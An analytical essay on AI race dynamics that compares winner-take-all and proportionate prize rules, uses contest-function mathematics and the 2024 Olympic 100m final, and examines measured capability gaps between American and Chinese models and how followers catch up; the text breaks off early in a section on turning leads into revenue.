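# Race dynamics in AI: whether a small lead brings proportionate gains or decides the outcome

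## The sprint analogy and the ways a lead can pay

The "AI race" usually refers to the competition to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. The competitors are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, backed by the governments of the United States and China. GZERO Media's *What is the “AI race” anyway?* (2026) describes effects ranging from tension between the two countries to local politics over where to build data centres.

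People who follow the AI race often agree on who is ahead but disagree on what being ahead is worth. The leader is the developer or country in front, and the follower is the next one behind. The lead is the gap between them, measured in time, test scores or useful work done. A prize rule is whatever determines the reward for a given lead.

### A small margin and a large prize

The men's 100 metres final at the Paris Olympics, on 4 August 2024, shows how disproportionate a reward can be to the lead that earns it. McAlister (2024) reported in *Noah Lyles wins Olympic men’s 100m gold in photo finish* that Noah Lyles of the United States finished in 9.784 seconds and Kishane Thompson of Jamaica in 9.789. The margin of five thousandths of a second was about 0.05% of the winning time, or some five centimetres of track at the runners' average speed. World Athletics (2024), the sport's international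 federation, reported a gap of 0.12 seconds between first and eighth, the smallest in any Olympic or world championship men's 100 metres final. The eighth-placed runner was 1.2% slower than Lyles.

In April of that year, World Athletics had promised US$50,000 to the winner of each of the 48 athletics events in Paris, becoming the first international federation to offer prize money at an Olympic Games. Only gold medallists would receive it, according to NBC Olympics. Thompson ran 99.95% as fast as Lyles but received none of the money. He did win a silver medal, which could also bring him sponsorship money, so only the federation's prize was strictly winner-take-all.

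For the 2028 Los Angeles Games, the federation has committed to paying silver and bronze medallists too, at lower rates. Losing by the same five centimetres will then cost the runner-up less prize money, though nothing about sprinting will have changed. In athletics, a committee writes the prize rule and can rewrite it. AI has no such committee, so people have to infer how rewards depend on the size of a lead from the way markets, laboratories and armies behave, and they have reached very different conclusions.

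Writers on AI use the word "sprint" in two senses that are easy to confuse. The first is about duration and contrasts a sprint with a marathon. A commentary from King's College London uses this sense when it calls AI "a marathon for the long-term, not a dash", because American firms' access to chips and capital should give them an advantage over years. The second sense, which has no single author, is about winning a large prize by a tiny margin. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, came close to it in November 2025 when he described China as "nanoseconds behind America". Fortune (2025) noted that he might have a vested interest in what he said about the race.

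Andrew Ng rejects the comparison between AI and a sprint. In *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (2025), he observes that a slight advantage in speed separates gold from silver in the Olympic 100 metres, whereas an advantage in AI "translates into a proportionate advantage in economic growth and national power". He still thinks the advantage is worth having. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, object to the sprint analogy for a different reason. They write that Washington imagines one "sprint for the ultimate prize" when the United States is in at least five races with China. These include races to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations, where the American position is weaker than in the race to innovate.

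How long a race lasts has little to do with how its prize is divided. A marathon can end in a photo finish and still award prize money only to the winner. Calling AI development a marathon therefore doesn't answer the claim that the winner takes everything.

### Frontier models, AGI and superintelligence

Most of the systems in the race are large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and which can write, reason and program computers. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The label is relative, so every model eventually loses it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the example of small Chinese models that run on an iPhone and perform at about the level of frontier models from a year earlier.

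Many accounts of the race treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the finish line, but the term has no agreed definition. It commonly means a system that can do nearly all mental work about as well as people do. Kahl and Mitre set a higher bar, a hypothetical AI "that could outthink the smartest humans". Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) uses the word for systems that would exceed human abilities in virtually every area. In politics, the distinction between the terms has begun to blur. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) points out that the White House now says "superintelligence" where it used to say "artificial intelligence".

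The looseness matters because a race needs a finish line that people can recognise. Ng expects AI to improve continuously, and he thinks that if a company or country declares it has reached AGI, the declaration will be more a marketing milestone than a technical one. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) contrasts AI with the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, which were goals anyone could understand. No two companies mean the same thing by "smart". But a vague word doesn't show that the effects will be gradual, since even continuous improvement could have sudden effects once it passes a threshold.

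### Four prize rules

Let A be the leader's strength and B the follower's, in the same unit, and suppose the prize is worth 100.

Under a winner-take-all rule the leader gets 100 whenever A is greater than B, and the follower gets nothing:

A's reward = 100 if A > B; 50 if A = B; 0 if A < B

The size of the margin has no effect. Five centimetres and fifty metres pay the same.

Under a proportionate rule the reward grows roughly in step with the lead:

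A's reward = 100 × A / (A + B)

If rewards are proportional to useful work, a leader who does 5% more than the follower gets 51.2 out of 100 and the follower gets 48.8, so the leader's share is 5% larger. Piecework pays this way, and Ng thinks a lead in AI also brings proportionate gains.

A threshold rule has a step in it. Below a certain size of lead, T, the two sides divide the prize much as they would under a proportionate rule. From T upwards the leader takes everything:

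A's reward = 100 × A / (A + B) if A's lead is below T; 100 if it is T or more

With T at 20%, the leader gets 51 from a lead of 5%, 53 from a lead of 15%, and 100 from a lead of 20%. Similarly, in a legislature of 100 seats, a party that needs two thirds of them to amend the constitution gains little from its 55th or 60th seat but a great deal from its 67th. Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a superiority large enough to achieve complete world domination, is a threshold of this kind.

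Compounding concerns what a lead does to the next lead:

lead next year = (1 + g) × lead this year

Here g is the annual rate at which the lead compounds. Suppose that a company starts 5% ahead in useful work done and that g is 50%. The lead grows to 7.5% after one year, 38% after five and 128% after eight, when the leader does more than twice as much work as the follower. Now suppose that a company starts with the same 5% lead, but rivals copy it so fast that g is minus 50%. After three years the lead is 0.6%, which is almost undetectable. RAND, an American research organisation, uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean an economic lead that widens by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

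Compounding can combine with any of the other rules. If the prize recurs every year and each year's payment is strictly proportionate, the company with the self-feeding 5% lead collects 51 in the first year, 65 after seven years of growth and 70 after eight. An observer who saw only the first payment would correctly see a modest reward for a modest lead that year, but would miss the later growth. Ng's letter shows some of this difficulty. He calls the advantage from AI proportionate, yet he also warns that a small company can become "an unstoppable force" if it keeps growing fast for several years, and he applies the lesson to China. Compounding growth need not widen a lead, since both sides may grow at the same rate. But if one side keeps growing faster, proportionate payments will become very unequal.

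### The ratio contest function

Economists have a formula that covers the ground between pure luck and winner-take-all. They use it for contests, meaning situations in which rivals spend effort or money to win something, such as an election, a lawsuit, a patent or a war. In *An Introduction to Contests*, Carmen Beviá and Luis Corchón credit the general idea to Gordon Tullock, who studied the money that firms spend on winning monopolies and other favours. The ratio form of the function is:

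A's share = A^r / (A^r + B^r)

The exponent r determines how steeply the reward rises with the lead. Suppose the leader is 5% stronger, so that A is 1.05 and B is 1. If r is 1, the leader's share is 1.05 divided by 2.05, or 51%. With the same strengths and an r of 10, 1.05 to the tenth power is 1.63, so the share is 1.63 divided by 2.63, or 62%. If r is 100, 1.05 to the hundredth power is about 131, and the share is 99%.

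| Size of A's lead | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (Lyles over Thompson) | 50.0% | 50.1% | 51.3% |
| 5% | 51.2% | 62.0% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% | almost 100% |

The top row shows how unusual a sprint is. Even with r at 100, the formula would have split the US$50,000 into roughly $25,600 for Lyles and $24,400 for Thompson. For Lyles to get 99% of it with a margin of 0.05%, r would have to be about 9,000. Anyone who says AI is like a sprint in this sense is making a very strong claim about r. A weaker claim may be enough for their purposes, because real leads in AI may be much larger than 0.05%. In the bottom row, an r of 10 already gives the leader nearly everything.

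Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe how the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference as r falls towards zero, and how the side with the greater effort wins with certainty, as under the winner-take-all rule, as r rises towards infinity. Between these extremes, *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls a contest "rich-rewarding" if r is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" if it is below. Beviá and Corchón (2024), in *Contest Success Functions*, use racing as their example of a contest in which "a little extra effort wins the field". They put soccer and some armed conflicts in another class, where the chance of winning is proportional to relative spending.

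r can be understood as a measure of how little luck matters. If each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock, and the better performance wins, then large shocks make effort matter less and r is low. When the shocks are small, r is high. Luck affected the sprint in Paris. Oblique Seville of Jamaica won his semi-final in 9.81 seconds, 0.02 ahead of Lyles, and then came eighth in the final. Thompson arrived with the fastest time in the world that year. Ability only partly determined the finishing order, but the finishing order alone determined the prize money. In AI, too, more chips and better researchers improve a company's chance of having the best model, but how much that model then earns depends on a separate exponent.

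The formula's output of 62% can mean two things. If the prize is divisible, A gets 62 and B gets 38. If the prize is indivisible, A has a 62% chance of getting all 100 and otherwise gets nothing. A's average is 62 either way. Beviá and Corchón note that the two readings generally lead to the same behaviour, except in contests that run over several rounds and in which a contestant can go bankrupt. In such a contest, a follower who loses an indivisible prize may have nothing left to spend on the next round, whereas a follower who gets a share of 38 can spend that.

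That exception seems close to what people fear about AI. The equivalence also requires contestants to care only about averages, and a government that thinks its survival is at stake will not value a 38% chance of everything the same as a certain 38%. Anyone can estimate r from yearly market shares, but if AI holds a single indivisible prize that somebody will win once, we may learn almost nothing about it from the years before then. Steady proportionate gains in those years would be compatible with either view.

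The choice of unit brings its own trouble. In the ratio form only the ratio of strengths counts, so doubling both sides changes nothing. Jia and colleagues also discuss a logit form, in which only the difference counts:

A's chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × (A − B)))

If m is 0.1 and the strengths are 105 and 100, the logit form gives A a 62% chance, about the same as the ratio form with r at 10. If both strengths double, to 210 and 200, the ratio form still gives 62%, but the logit form gives 73% because the difference has grown from 5 to 10. So whether a constant percentage lead becomes more valuable as AI improves depends on which form is right, and we can't settle that with mathematics. To use either formula, we would also have to decide how much strength "three months ahead" or "five points higher on a test" represents.

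### Races with and without a finish line

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the best-known statement of the view that the United States must win. It opens by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan compares this race with the space race, which it counts as an American victory, and calls the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". Companies have encouraged this view. After President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told an Axios event that whoever wins "ends up building the AI rails for the world".

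The rewards described in *America's AI Action Plan* are less winner-take-all than its language suggests. The White House expects the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" to set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". A technical standard can be winner-take-all, since the world may settle on one, but economic and military benefits vary in size. Many of the plan's policies also assume that rewards depend on use. The plan identifies slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, as the bottleneck, and its official web page attributes growth and new jobs to the uses of the technology. A government that believed the first country to build some system would take the whole prize would have less reason to care how quickly hospitals adopt it.

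*AI Race*, an essay by Prasad and Welch for the newsletter ChinaTalk, distinguishes definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race has a clear finish line and an irreversible result, and positions along the way hardly matter. A marathon is one example, and a race to colonise the Moon is another, because dislodging the first colony would cost far more than founding it did. An indefinite race has no finish line, relative position matters throughout, and either side can later reverse a win or a loss. Prasad and Welch illustrate this with the joke about two hikers and a bear, in which the man lacing up his running shoes only has to outrun his friend. Their historical example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. When Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, a battleship that was faster and had more guns than its peers, Germany responded by building its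 own dreadnoughts, and neither navy gained a lead that the other had no hope of overturning.

Prasad and Welch class AI as an indefinite race, one with no finish line, but still conclude that the United States must stay ahead. Their main worry is that China could take the lead temporarily. If China's leaders saw that they had caught up but did not expect to stay level, they might feel they had to move against Taiwan now or never. This argument doesn't depend on the race ever ending.

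Their categories are less distinct than they appear, though. A hiker caught by the bear cannot reverse the result. They also fear that if China had transformative AI first, the gap between American and Chinese output could widen exponentially. Such a gap would be very hard to close, so an indefinite race with a compounding lead can become a definite one without anyone crossing a finish line. An editor's note in the same essay raises another problem, which is that rivals can misjudge which technologies will matter. Before 1914 navies invested too little in submarines, and the importance of aircraft carriers surprised many people in the Second World War.

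Other writers think the race analogy fails because AI has no finish line. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, make this case at the greatest length. They argue that a race has an end point after which the order is fixed, while military AI is an accumulation of capabilities with no such point. Knowledge also leaks to rivals through publications, imitation and theft, so the leading country's progress often helps its followers advance. They conclude that a lead brings only a small, brief reward. They allow that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but they attribute these to industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how that rivals cannot easily copy.

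Arbel and Tokson argue that AI technology alone would not give the leading country a permanent military victory. That country would have to use its advantage to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or force lasting submission by credibly threatening annihilation. If this is what "winning" means, they say, officials should tell the public. This is a good point, but it shows only that winning could involve a war, not that the gains would be small.

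The space race, the White House's own example, gives the objectors some support. The Soviet Union put the first human in space and the United States reached the Moon first, but both countries then gave up sending people further for decades, as Axios recalls. The United States also clearly won the race to the atomic bomb, but the Lowy Institute commentary on AI races points out that it could not keep its monopoly. The commentary's author expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, and doubts that there is any "shiny medal for first place". That doubt does not hold if the advantage is decisive immediately, before anyone can follow.

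The objection that AI has no finish line is strong against a rule that awards the prize to whoever is first on a particular day, because being first that day cannot by itself decide a contest that never ends. The objection doesn't apply to threshold or compounding rules, which need no end point. A head start in a savings account, for example, can grow without limit. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system advanced enough to improve itself gains advantages quickly, could produce a durable lead. They doubt such a lead would last, because returns to research usually diminish, chips and electricity would become the bottleneck, and rivals would soon enter the same cycle. These are claims about the speed of progress, which the sprint metaphor cannot confirm or refute.

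Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, takes a position in between that depends on conditions. He and Tal Feldman set out eight possible worlds in *Foreign Affairs*. In the first, superintelligence is near, AI improves itself, and catching up is hard. Sullivan said in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026) that this world would not quite be winner-take-all, but "winner take a heck of a lot". The ratio function can produce a similar outcome. With r at 10 and a lead of 15%, the leader gets 80 of the 100. In another of the eight worlds, followers catch up without much difficulty. Sullivan said we might be in this world because of distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. He said "we're in much less of a winner-take-all world" if rivals soon copy any advance.

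He says that the heads of major American laboratories believe in the first world, but he doesn't say which he expects himself. According to Sweet (2026), in *Who’ll win AI race?*, the economist Jason Furman thinks that being first will probably matter only in some areas. On that view, it is a mistake to look for a single r, since a chatbot, a new drug and a cyberweapon might each have a different one.

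A government that expects the winner to take all will race harder, whether or not it is right. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks him which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would become military domination.

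## How large AI leads are and how long they last

Two of Bauschard's questions are how large the lead is and how long it lasts. Both have numerical estimates, but these differ, sometimes even for the same model on the same day.

### Months, points and prices

There are three common ways to measure a lead. We can count how many months after the leader the follower reaches a given level of ability, compare their test scores, or compare what they charge for work of the same quality.

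Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmark tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November.

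We can convert those 5 points into time using the rate at which the best score has risen, about 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

lead in time = 5 points / 14 points a year = 0.36 years, or about 4.3 months

On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so a lead worth four months of progress had lasted at most eight days.

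Both numbers can be right. The frontier has usually taken 4.3 months to gain five points, but that figure predicts how long a rival will need only if the rival starts from the old record on the day of the release and then improves at the average pace. OpenAI had presumably already been working on GPT-6.2 for some time.

Converting points to months also assumes that scores rise at a steady pace. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year, so a five-point lead in early 2024 amounted to ten months. Fable 5.2 may be a sign that the pace has changed again. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to record-setting models up to June 2026. The line reaches about 168 in early November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that interval. If the best score now rises faster than 14 points a year, a five-point lead amounts to less than about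 four months. The scores are also imprecise. The 90% interval for the earlier Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide.

A model that trails in capability can still lead on price. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28.

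CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a far smaller difference because it compared V4 Pro with an American model of similar ability that did not cost much more per word. Only GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, but its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. OpenAI was therefore already selling a model roughly as capable as V4 Pro at a similar price. Much of the forty-five-fold difference probably comes from comparing a new, cheap model with an old flagship.

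### Leads between companies

Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set a new record on the index, ten from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Google's records lasted 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days at the end of that year, so OpenAI led for all but 39 days of 2025. Popularity was less stable. Asia Society cites data from Cursor, a coding tool, in which the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025.

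Anthropic took the record in June 2026 with a score less than one point above OpenAI's, equal to about three weeks of progress. In mid-August the best models from Google, xAI and Meta were five to seven points below Anthropic's, or four and a half to six months behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a similar lag for Amazon, whose Ergo model took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5 on a different index.

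All of these figures count from the day a model becomes available, so they miss whatever a company has built but not released. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Google's sixteen-day lead that spring was therefore only over OpenAI's released models, because OpenAI had shown a version of o3 more than three months earlier. The index data also omit Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026 and counted among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, and outsiders can't compare their unreleased models with those of American companies.

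### The gap between the United States and China

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. To calculate the Chinese lag for each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and counts the time since the best American score was last no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Over those three years the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. The maximum came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, some experts had estimated a longer American lead, of three years or more, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*.

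Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. If we apply the same method to the September 2026 index scores, China was 7.1 months behind on 15 July and 4.4 months behind the next day. The lag falls suddenly when a strong model comes out, then grows by a day each day until the next one.

Press coverage suggested a much smaller gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at programming the visible parts of websites in tests by the evaluator Arena. Chow wrote that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as writing that the model had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

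A week after Kimi K3's release, however, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model did less than half as well as the top American models in a joint hacking assessment by AISI and CAISI. The assessment included ExploitBench, which, according to CAISI, measures whether a model can build a working attack from a known security flaw.

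| Measure | What Kimi K3 is compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI index, next record above it | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI index, next record below it | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI index, trend line | the trend on about 10 February 2026 | 5.1 months |
| Artificial Analysis ranking, a recent model it beat | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 7 weeks |
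| Artificial Analysis ranking, a model still ahead | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 5 weeks |
| AISI and CAISI hacking assessment | average of top American models | 32.2% against 76.2% |

Models rarely have identical scores, so scaling01 suggests three ways to measure a follower's lag in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The follower can be compared with the next higher-scoring frontier model, the next lower-scoring one, or a smooth trend. scaling01 prefers the trend, though for Kimi K3 the choice changes the estimated lag by less than a month.

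The much shorter gaps come from comparing Kimi K3 with recent models that had not necessarily set records. Claude Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old when Kimi K3 beat it on the ranking by Artificial Analysis, another evaluator. But Opus 4.8 was not the best American model when it came out, since GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored higher on the Epoch index in March. So a company can match a model released seven weeks ago and still be more than four months behind the frontier.

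AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old American model on the short tasks but only an almost seven-month-old one on the long attack. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3's low score suggests that the best Chinese model had not made that jump by July. A five-month lag may mean a small difference in ability when progress is slow and a very large one just after the leader has jumped.

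The size of the measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months before it. CAISI put it eight months behind, level with GPT-5, and the two models also score almost the same on the Epoch index, at 149 for V4 Pro and 150 for GPT-5. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some use private questions, which are harder for a developer to train for. It combined the results using item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The chance of solving a task follows the logit form from contest theory, with the task's difficulty in place of a rival's strength. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task that V4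 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The gap between the two models varied widely by benchmark. V4 Pro got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100% on one set of competition mathematics problems, which had become too easy to show much difference between them. On abstract puzzles the scores were 46% and 79%, and on hacking tasks they were 32% and 71%.

Many accounts give the gap as a percentage, which is less informative than other ways of stating it. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. That cannot be right if both figures used the same measure, because Stanford's was lower.

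On the Epoch index, Kimi K3 was 3.2% below Claude Fable 5, a gap that represents more than four months of progress. That percentage depends on how Epoch set its scale, because the index has no true zero. If Epoch had anchored the scale at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same two models would be 8.2% apart. A sprinter's time does have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that Lyles won by 0.05%.

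Even on the same index, a gap can look larger in points than in months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. At a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. One likely reason for the difference is that when the leader jumps ahead, the gap in points widens at once, while the lag in months grows only as time passes.

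The latest figures have the same problem. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched an American closed model within 93 days on one index. It was still 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Short-lived advances and a lasting lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that giving up safety permanently makes sense only if the resulting burst of speed produces a durable lead. He thinks it doesn't, because AI is software and spreads quickly, and he points out that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

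His percentages are weak evidence, for the reasons above, and Stanford's later figure of 2.7% doesn't continue the downward trend. The lag in months supports him better. Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese companies matched a typical American advance after about seven months. But American companies stayed ahead throughout, because they had usually set a new record by the time anyone matched the old one.

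If gains are proportionate to the lead, a lead that companies keep renewing is valuable because it brings a little more benefit every year. If the outcome turns on reaching a threshold first, the value of a seven-month lead depends on whether anyone can do something decisive in that time, and automated research could increase how much they can do. But Abiri's opponents also have to show how much delay safety rules would cause. A test that delayed each American release by three weeks would leave most of a seven-month lead intact.

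### How followers catch up

The best-known case of catching up began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models. OpenAI showed that accuracy rose as a model used more computation for reasoning, but it did not publish the full training method and hid the model's complete reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139.7 on the Epoch index, compared with 135.8 for o1-preview and 136.6 for o1-mini.

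The full version of o1, released by OpenAI in December 2024, scored 142.7. DeepSeek came within a point of that score in May 2025 with an updated R1, so it trailed the finished model by a little over five months. The well-known four-month figure is the lag behind OpenAI's early versions.

Just by releasing o1, OpenAI showed its rivals that the approach worked. A company can hide its method, but selling a product still reveals that the product is possible. Knowing this saves competitors a great deal of time and money, because a laboratory has many research directions to choose from and most of them fail.

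Followers can also learn a leader's methods from what it publishes. DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained R1 by rewarding correct answers, and let anyone download the model. Asia Society notes that Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed papers with their major releases, so American companies can learn from the papers without copying the models' answers.

Open weights save a follower most of the cost of training. Cursor's advanced coding model, which the company said it had trained itself, turned out to be an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, but the leading American ones are closed. Open weights therefore help explain how a small American company can catch up with Moonshot, and why businesses adopt cheap Chinese models, but not how Moonshot catches up with Anthropic.

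Distillation, or training on a rival's answers, is a more likely explanation there. It takes far fewer resources than finding out by trial and error what a good answer looks like. But the follower needs access to the rival's model, so it normally has to wait for the release, and its own model learns only from the kinds of questions the follower asked.

The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, and it suggested that Kimi K3's weak hacking results supported the accusation. The results could be weak because Moonshot copied answers on general subjects but could not get answers about hacking, or because it did not try hard to train the model to hack.

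Asia Society responds that almost all laboratories, including American ones, distil one another's models. It doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That is a reasonable objection to the claim that China only copies, but we can't tell from it how many months distillation saves, which is what matters for the size of the lead.

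Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals, reportedly for very high pay. Its best new model was 11.6 points below the record on the Epoch index in April 2025 and 6.0 points below it a year later. Meta also spent heavily on chips during that year, so we can't attribute all of this improvement to its new staff.

Theft could be the fastest way for a rival to catch up, because someone who copies a model's weights has the finished model without training it. Asia Society mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, and that Anthropic had accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither incident would by itself give a rival the weights.

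### What slows followers down

All of these channels carry information, which is easy to copy. Chips and factories are harder to copy. The standard example is extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The physics is public, but only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines commercially. They produce light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin and direct it with extremely smooth mirrors. ASML and its suppliers spent decades learning to make these parts work together reliably. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learned it through practice and could not fully write it down. Even Asia Society, which criticises American export controls, puts Chinese alternatives one to two generations behind the most advanced Western ones.

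Having more chips does not guarantee a better model, though. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train R1, and that xAI used about 3.5 × 10^26 to train Grok 3, which came out a month later. The two models have nearly the same score, even though R1 took roughly a ninetieth of the computation. But these estimates leave out failed experiments and the chips needed to serve customers. Both take money, and American companies have a lot of it. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in Stanford's latest count, according to Caixin Global.

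The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and people disagree about whether this has worked. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, describe China as catching up rapidly despite the restrictions. Asia Society argues that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the restrictions. But CAISI estimated the gap at eight months that same spring, and it might have closed faster without them.

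It was also an imperfect test of a chip shortage, because Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. According to Asia Society, Beijing also added to the shortage at home by requiring companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips, even after Washington had allowed their sale.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires companies to get licences for advanced AI chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to these chips entirely.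 EconoTimes gives the same forecast and adds that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027.

Releasing models less often would increase Moonshot's average lag behind the American frontier, even if each model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose that each new model matches the frontier of four months earlier. If Moonshot releases one every six months, its lag grows from four months to ten before the next release and averages seven. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows from four months to sixteen and averages ten, three months longer. Having less computing power might increase the lag further, although other Chinese companies could fill some of the gaps between Moonshot's releases with their own.

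Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, roughly a couple of months more than the 2023–2025 average. This is still a forecast. By early December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, too short a time to show in the scores of new models. When it does, its effect will be hard to separate from that of the simultaneous American crackdown on distillation.

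## From a better model to revenue and economic growth

How much a few extra months of lag would hurt China depends on how a lead in capability turns into income. Customers pay for finished work, and a country's output grows when its people and firms get more done. A lead can grow or shrink when the model works on real tasks, when customers choose a supplier, and when they fit the model into their work.

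### From index points to finished projects

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it scored 5 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch index. The gap was much larger in finished work. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index, and GPT-6 Astra completed about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

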